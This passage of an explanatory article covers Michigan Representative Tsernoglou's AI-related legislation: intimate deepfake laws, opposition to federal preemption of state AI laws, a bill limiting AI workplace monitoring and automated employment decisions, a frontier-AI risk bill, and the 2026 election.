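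The attorney general's department, the Michigan Sheriffs' Association and the Michigan Coalition to End Domestic and Sexual Violence supported the two bills, according to the House Fiscal Agency's *Protection from Intimate Deep Fakes Act* (2024). The House passed Tsernoglou's bill 108–2 on June 12, a far wider margin than the election bills received.

The bill then sat in a Senate committee for six months. On December 20, 2024, the Senate took it out of committee and moved it to third reading, the last stage before a vote, but Open States' *HB 5569* (2024) records no vote. The Senate had made no amendments, so passing the bill would have sent it to Whitmer. It died when the session ended.

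Tsernoglou and Bierlein tried again on January 30, 2025, with their roles reversed. Republicans now controlled the House, and Bierlein sponsored the main bill, House Bill 4047, with Tsernoglou as a co-sponsor. She sponsored the sentencing companion, House Bill 4048, which lists the more serious form of the offense as a Class F felony. Her bill was the minor one, particularly because Michigan judges treat sentencing guidelines as advisory, according to the Senate Fiscal Agency's *Protect. from Intimate Deepfake Act; Enact* (2025). But the main act follows her 2024 bill section by section and keeps its title, so she deserves more credit than the 2025 sponsorship implies.

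Both bills passed the House 104–1 in April and the Senate 32–0 in August. The Senate had amended House Bill 4047, and the House accepted the changes 97–5, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4047 / Public Act 11* (2025). Whitmer signed both on August 26, 2025. Tsernoglou called the bills the start of "a long, bumpy journey" toward regulating AI, according to the Michigan Governor's Office's *Governor Whitmer Signs Bills to Protect Michiganders from Sexual Exploitation* (2025).

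The Michigan Legislature's *Protection from Intimate Deep Fakes Act* (2025) took effect the same day. It covers fakes that a reasonable person would believe and that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in a sexual act. Making one can be a crime even if nobody else sees it. The basic offense is a misdemeanor, with up to a year in jail, a $3,000 fine, or both. It becomes a felony, with up to three years' imprisonment and a $5,000 fine, if the offender seeks profit, intends to harass or harm the victim, has a previous conviction, or posts the fake on a website, which could cover much online sharing.

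Victims can sue under a pseudonym for their losses, their distress and any profit the offender made. Unlike the election law, the act lets a court issue a temporary restraining order, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for disobeying it. Consent is a defense only if the person shown signed a written agreement that describes the image. Representative Steve Carra, a Republican, proposed in April 2025 to accept any consent as a defense, but the House rejected his amendment on a voice vote, according to MichiganVotes. The act makes exceptions for criminal investigations, court proceedings, medical treatment and matters of public interest.

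The 2025 act is easier on defendants than the 2024 bill in some respects and harder in others. It leaves out the civil fine of up to $100,000, payable to the victim, that the Michigan Legislature's *Substitute for House Bill No. 5569* (2024) allowed, and it defines intimate parts more narrowly. But the 2024 bill required proof that the offender knew the fake would cause harm or recklessly disregarded the risk. Under the act, it is enough that the offender "reasonably should have known", which is easier to prove.

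The 2024 bill shielded internet services and phone networks that carried other people's content. The act also shields developers of the tools that make deepfakes, provided that they did not design, market or deploy the tool for nonconsensual sexual fakes and that their terms of service prohibit explicit ones. Representative Jason Morgan, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, tried to delete this exemption in August 2025, but his amendment also failed on a voice vote.

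## In the minority: federal limits on state AI law, AI at work and the 2026 election

Tsernoglou chaired no committee when she began her second term in January 2025. Michigan House Democrats list her on the Oversight Committee and its subcommittees on public health and food security and on state and local assistance programs. She is minority vice chair of the assistance programs subcommittee, making her its lead Democrat, but the Republican chair sets the agenda. None of these posts gave her a say over election or criminal law, the subjects of most of her earlier successes.

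A minority member can still change the law when enough of the majority agrees, as happened with the sexual deepfake acts of 2025. Without Republican help, Tsernoglou could introduce bills and argue for them in public, but she couldn't get them a vote.

Outside AI, Tsernoglou joined Koleszar and Representative Stephen Wooden in May 2025 to announce a set of election bills, including one to ensure that legislators live in the districts they represent. She opposed Republican proposals to require proof of citizenship for voter registration and to ban ranked-choice voting. The House passed the ranked-choice ban that August. In April 2026 she and her colleagues introduced nine bills on PFAS, House Bills 5890 to 5898, according to Michigan House Democrats. Some Republicans supported her animal welfare bills, including Brian BeGole and Joseph Aragona, who joined her on "Buddy's Law", named after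 a dog that froze to death on a chain in 2021. She also reintroduced her bills on pet costs for crime victims who have to move and on insurers that ask about dog breeds.

### Federal attempts to block state AI laws

In May 2025, Congress was considering a large budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for 10 years. The clause covered any state or local law regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", according to Michigan News Source. Congress can override state law, which is called preemption, and often does so when it sets a national standard, but this clause set no standard to replace the state laws.

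Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, made that objection in a letter with 39 other attorneys general. Her office's *AG Nessel Joins Coalition Opposing Moratorium to Prohibit State AI Regulations* (2025) cited the state's limits on AI in political campaigns and the sexual deepfake bills, which the Michigan House had just passed.

The U.S. Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause, and Trump signed the budget bill without it on July 4. Three days later, Tsernoglou and Bierlein announced a letter asking Michigan's members of Congress to reject any provision that would preempt state or local AI laws, in that year's budget bill "and beyond", and to help enact AI policy instead of erasing it. Because the bill had already been signed, the request mattered mainly for later attempts at preemption. The two legislators wrote that constituents kept bringing them "horror stories" about the misuse of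 AI, and listed online threats to young people, scams aimed at seniors and new pressures on workers and creators, according to Michigan House Democrats' *Tsernoglou Looks for Answers on Concerning AI Language in Federal Bill* (2025).

Supporters of a moratorium tried again that fall, this time through the annual defense bill. The White House was also considering an executive order to preempt state AI laws. In the *Matsui Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order* (2025), released by Rep. Matsui's office, members of Congress opposed both plans and cited the 99–1 vote. Congress left the moratorium out of the defense bill too.

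Technology companies argue that they can't keep up with a different set of rules in every state. In Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Group of State Lawmakers Condemn Federal AI Preemption Efforts*, Tsernoglou replied that the states have mostly banned the same things, such as sexual images made without consent and the use of AI to deceive voters, seniors and children. She said Michigan had only "a handful of laws" on AI, all against harassment, deception or fraud.

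Her answer works well for sexual deepfakes, since Congress itself made sharing them a crime in the Take It Down Act of 2025. It is weaker for election deepfakes, because the states that regulate them use different time limits, and some ban what Michigan allows with a disclaimer. A few months later she proposed detailed rules for every employer that monitors its staff with software, which would make the answer harder to give.

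Trump signed the executive order in December 2025. An order can't repeal a state law, so this one directs the U.S. attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directs federal agencies to withhold some funding, including money for rural broadband, from states that keep laws the agencies consider burdensome. Opponents had challenged the order in court by June 2026, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

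In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of another proposal, the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, organized a letter against it, signed by 203 legislators from 42 states, split almost evenly between the parties.

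The draft was narrower than the 2025 clause. Michigan's deepfake laws mainly regulate what people do with AI, not how companies develop it, so the draft as worded would not override them. But the letter warned that technology companies would use the provision to challenge laws in court that Congress had not meant to override.

### A bill on AI at work

On February 23, 2026, Tsernoglou held a press conference with union leaders about House Bill 5579, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Security for Employees Act, and introduced it the next day. Julie Brixie, who had beaten her in the 2018 primary, appeared with her. Supporters call the bill the RAISE Act, a name it shares with a different New York law about frontier AI developers.

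The bill covers two kinds of software. An electronic monitoring tool collects data on what employees do or communicate without anyone observing them directly. An automated decisions tool is any computational process, including AI, that assists or replaces human judgment in decisions about employees. These definitions come from an AI-generated summary in BillTrack50's *MI HB5579* (2026).

The bill's rules for automated decisions tools are stricter. Employers could not use them to make employment decisions, except to screen large numbers of job applications for set criteria or to assess applicants' job skills. Unions say the bill would prohibit the use of AI to set wages. Driscoll (2026), in *Michigan's New Bill Takes Aim at AI Employee Surveillance*, describes a ban that also covers disciplinary decisions, while Michigan News Source says only that the bill would limit AI's role in wages and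 discipline.

Employers could still monitor staff to track production, assess performance, comply with the law, protect safety or help staff do their jobs. They could not monitor them in bathrooms, locker rooms or similar private places, and the bill would restrict the collection of health and wellness data.

A call center might want software that records employees' screens and flags anyone whose mouse stays still for two minutes. Before using it, the company would have to assess whether the software might be biased, lead to discrimination or invade privacy, and publish the assessment. It would have to tell employees in writing what it planned to do and get their written consent, and it could not penalize those who opted out. If the monitoring affected wages or working conditions, the company would also have to negotiate with any union.

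Once the software was running, a supervisor could use the records to assess performance, but the company could not let the software dock anyone's pay. An employee with a low score could challenge it. The company could keep the data for up to three years and could not sell it, Davidson reported. If hackers stole the data, the company would owe the affected employees certain benefits. The bill would also require audits, and violations could lead to civil fines and damages, according to the Michigan Chamber's *Michigan lawmakers propose strict limits on how employers can use AI* (2026).

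The hardest distinction to draw is between monitoring workers and making decisions about them. The bill would let an employer use software to assess performance, but its definition of an automated decisions tool includes software that assists human judgment. A manager who looks at a productivity score before choosing whom to promote is arguably using both kinds of software. Read literally, the definition might also cover a spreadsheet that ranks salespeople by revenue. The scope of the opt-out is also unclear. Driscoll says it applies to "certain tracking", which would be workable, but a right to refuse all monitoring would make it difficult for an employer to monitor for safety or legal compliance.

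### The unions' case and the employers' objections

The Michigan AFL-CIO, the state's largest labor federation, began a statewide campaign on AI with the bill. Its president, Ron Bieber, said that AI without strong guardrails would put tens of millions of jobs at risk and worsen inequality (Michigan AFL-CIO, 2026). Protecting those jobs would take more than this bill, because none of its reported provisions would stop an employer from replacing workers with AI. Bieber called the bill a necessary first step and said that it must be "one of many".

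Jeff Breslin, a registered nurse who heads the union at Sparrow Hospital in Lansing, said he had seen AI used to second-guess decisions about care, according to Michigan Public's *Democrat-led bill looks to regulate AI workplace monitoring in Michigan* (2026). He feared that hospitals would discipline nurses on the basis of software that missed the details of a patient's case. Michigan House Democrats (2026) said the bill would bar employers from punishing employees for ignoring or disagreeing with an AI tool. This would also protect patients, since a nurse who fears discipline has a reason to follow a recommendation she believes is wrong.

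Tsernoglou focused on privacy and discrimination. Her examples included employers that track bathroom breaks or dock pay when a worker's computer mouse stops moving, and she warned that facial recognition software could misjudge employees based on their expressions or movements. She called the result a "Big Brother" environment.

Companies that sell monitoring software say it makes employees more productive. One of them, KeepActive, advertises that just installing its software helps keep a team "in check". The bill's supporters see that pressure as part of the problem. Driscoll reports that a third of employees feel pushed to work faster because they know someone is watching, and almost a quarter take fewer breaks to avoid looking idle.

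The Michigan Chamber of Commerce published its objections on February 25. It said employers need flexibility to use AI for safety, productivity and competitiveness, and that broad mandates could discourage innovation and create needless paperwork. It also said the fines, damages and audits would expose companies to legal risk even when they used AI responsibly. It wanted legislators to rely on "verified facts" instead of assumptions or isolated anecdotes.

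Tsernoglou had addressed some of this two days earlier. She said she wanted to work with small and large businesses so that they used monitoring properly, and that the bill did not ban AI tools outright but required impact assessments, human oversight and proof that the monitoring was relevant to the job (Murphy, 2026, *Michigan Democrats, labor unions push bill to limit AI workplace surveillance*). Her description is fair for the monitoring rules but less accurate for automated decisions tools, which employers could use only in hiring.

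The Chamber's complaint about evidence is partly right. Tsernoglou's press release says that 74% of employers use online monitoring tools and 67% use biometric tracking, such as facial recognition or fingerprint scans, but it does not name the studies. Those figures also don't measure how often monitoring harms anyone. But requiring notice is hardly radical, since Connecticut and Delaware already require employers to give written notice before they monitor employees electronically. The Chamber's more serious objections concern the bill's other requirements.

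### Support for the bill and its progress

All 48 sponsors of House Bill 5579 are Democrats, nearly the whole caucus. Tsernoglou had given copies to several Republicans, but none had agreed to sponsor it by the time she announced it. She told reporters that workers belong to every party and "probably don't want to be spied on", as Murphy reported. The contrast with her deepfake bills arises because few organized interests defend sexual deepfakes, whereas this bill would impose costs on many employers, and the state's main business lobby opposed it within days.

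Reporters also asked whether Trump's executive order could block the bill. Tsernoglou told them she did not put much weight on the order but accepted that courts might have to decide whether Michigan could enforce the new rules.

The House sent the bill to its Economic Competitiveness Committee the day she introduced it. Six months later, in late August 2026, LegiScan's *MI HB5579* (2026) showed no further progress.

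The proposal had a better chance in the Senate, where Democrats held the majority. Senator Darrin Camilleri introduced a companion, Senate Bill 1077, on June 24, and the Michigan AFL-CIO's *State Senator Darrin Camilleri puts workers first in latest step* (2026) credited him and Tsernoglou with "leading the charge". LegiScan's *MI SB1077* (2026) lists 17 Democratic sponsors and one Republican, while the proposal had no Republican support in the House. In September the Senate bill was still in the Labor Committee.

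### Advanced AI and data centers

In June 2025, Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced House Bill 4668, the Michigan bill that most resembles New York's RAISE Act. It concerns foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The bill applies to developers that have used at least $100 million worth of computing power on such models in the past 12 months and at least $5 million worth on a single model.

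These companies would have to publish a plan for managing "critical risks", report on those risks every 90 days and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not retaliate against employees who reported a critical risk to the authorities. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation of the rules on safety plans and audits.

According to the House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), a critical risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or to more than $1 million in damage. Under that definition, the harm would have to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack, or conduct by the model itself that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Gander Newsroom gives the damage threshold as $100 million, which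 would exclude many ordinary cyberattacks.

Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported that the bill had support from both parties. But it was still in committee in February 2026, and its last recorded step was in September 2025, according to BillTrack50's *MI HB4668* (2025).

Tsernoglou has had little occasion to take a formal position on the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), which had Lightner as its only sponsor at introduction. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, which Tsernoglou had left, and had not reached the House floor by February 2026. The announcements on her House news page through April 2026 mention neither the bill nor the risks of advanced AI.

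They do not mention data centers either, although those became a major issue in the House that year. In February, Representative Jennifer Wortz, a Republican, proposed halting new data centers until April 2027 (MichiganVotes, *2026 House Bill 5594*, 2026). House Democrats announced their own package in June. It would make data centers pay the full cost of supplying them with electricity, limit their water use and require developers to negotiate benefits for the surrounding community (News From The States, 2026).

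### The 2026 election

Tsernoglou sought a third term in 2026 and had no opponent in the Democratic primary, according to the voter guide Branch Politics. Her two earlier wins showed that the district is safe for a Democrat.

The statewide results on November 3 changed the prospects for her bills. Democrats regained the House, expanded their Senate majority from 20 seats to 23 and kept the governorship with Jocelyn Benson, the secretary of state, whose department had supported the AI advertising labels in 2023. Democrats will control the governorship and both chambers for only the second time in more than four decades.

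Democrats had won at least 60 House seats by the next morning, with several races undecided (Hermani, 2026, *Democrats take full control of Legislature, Michigan government. What to expect*). The last race to be called, on November 6, also went to a Democrat, Shannon Dare Wayne (Nieman, 2026, *Democrat wins District 31 House seat in final Michigan race*).

With 60 seats, Democrats can pass a bill like House Bill 5579 without Republican votes even if business groups persuade as many as four Democrats in competitive districts to vote no. In 2023, they needed every Democratic vote to pass a bill without Republican support.

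Assuming Tsernoglou held her seat, she will return to the majority in January 2027, when a new Speaker will appoint the committees. Benson's first promise after the election was a state voting rights act, a subject Tsernoglou has more experience with than most legislators.

Republicans keep control of the House until then. If House Bill 5579 and its Senate companion are still unfinished when the session ends in December, they will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new House and Senate. The same applies to the PFAS bills and Lightner's bill on AI developers.
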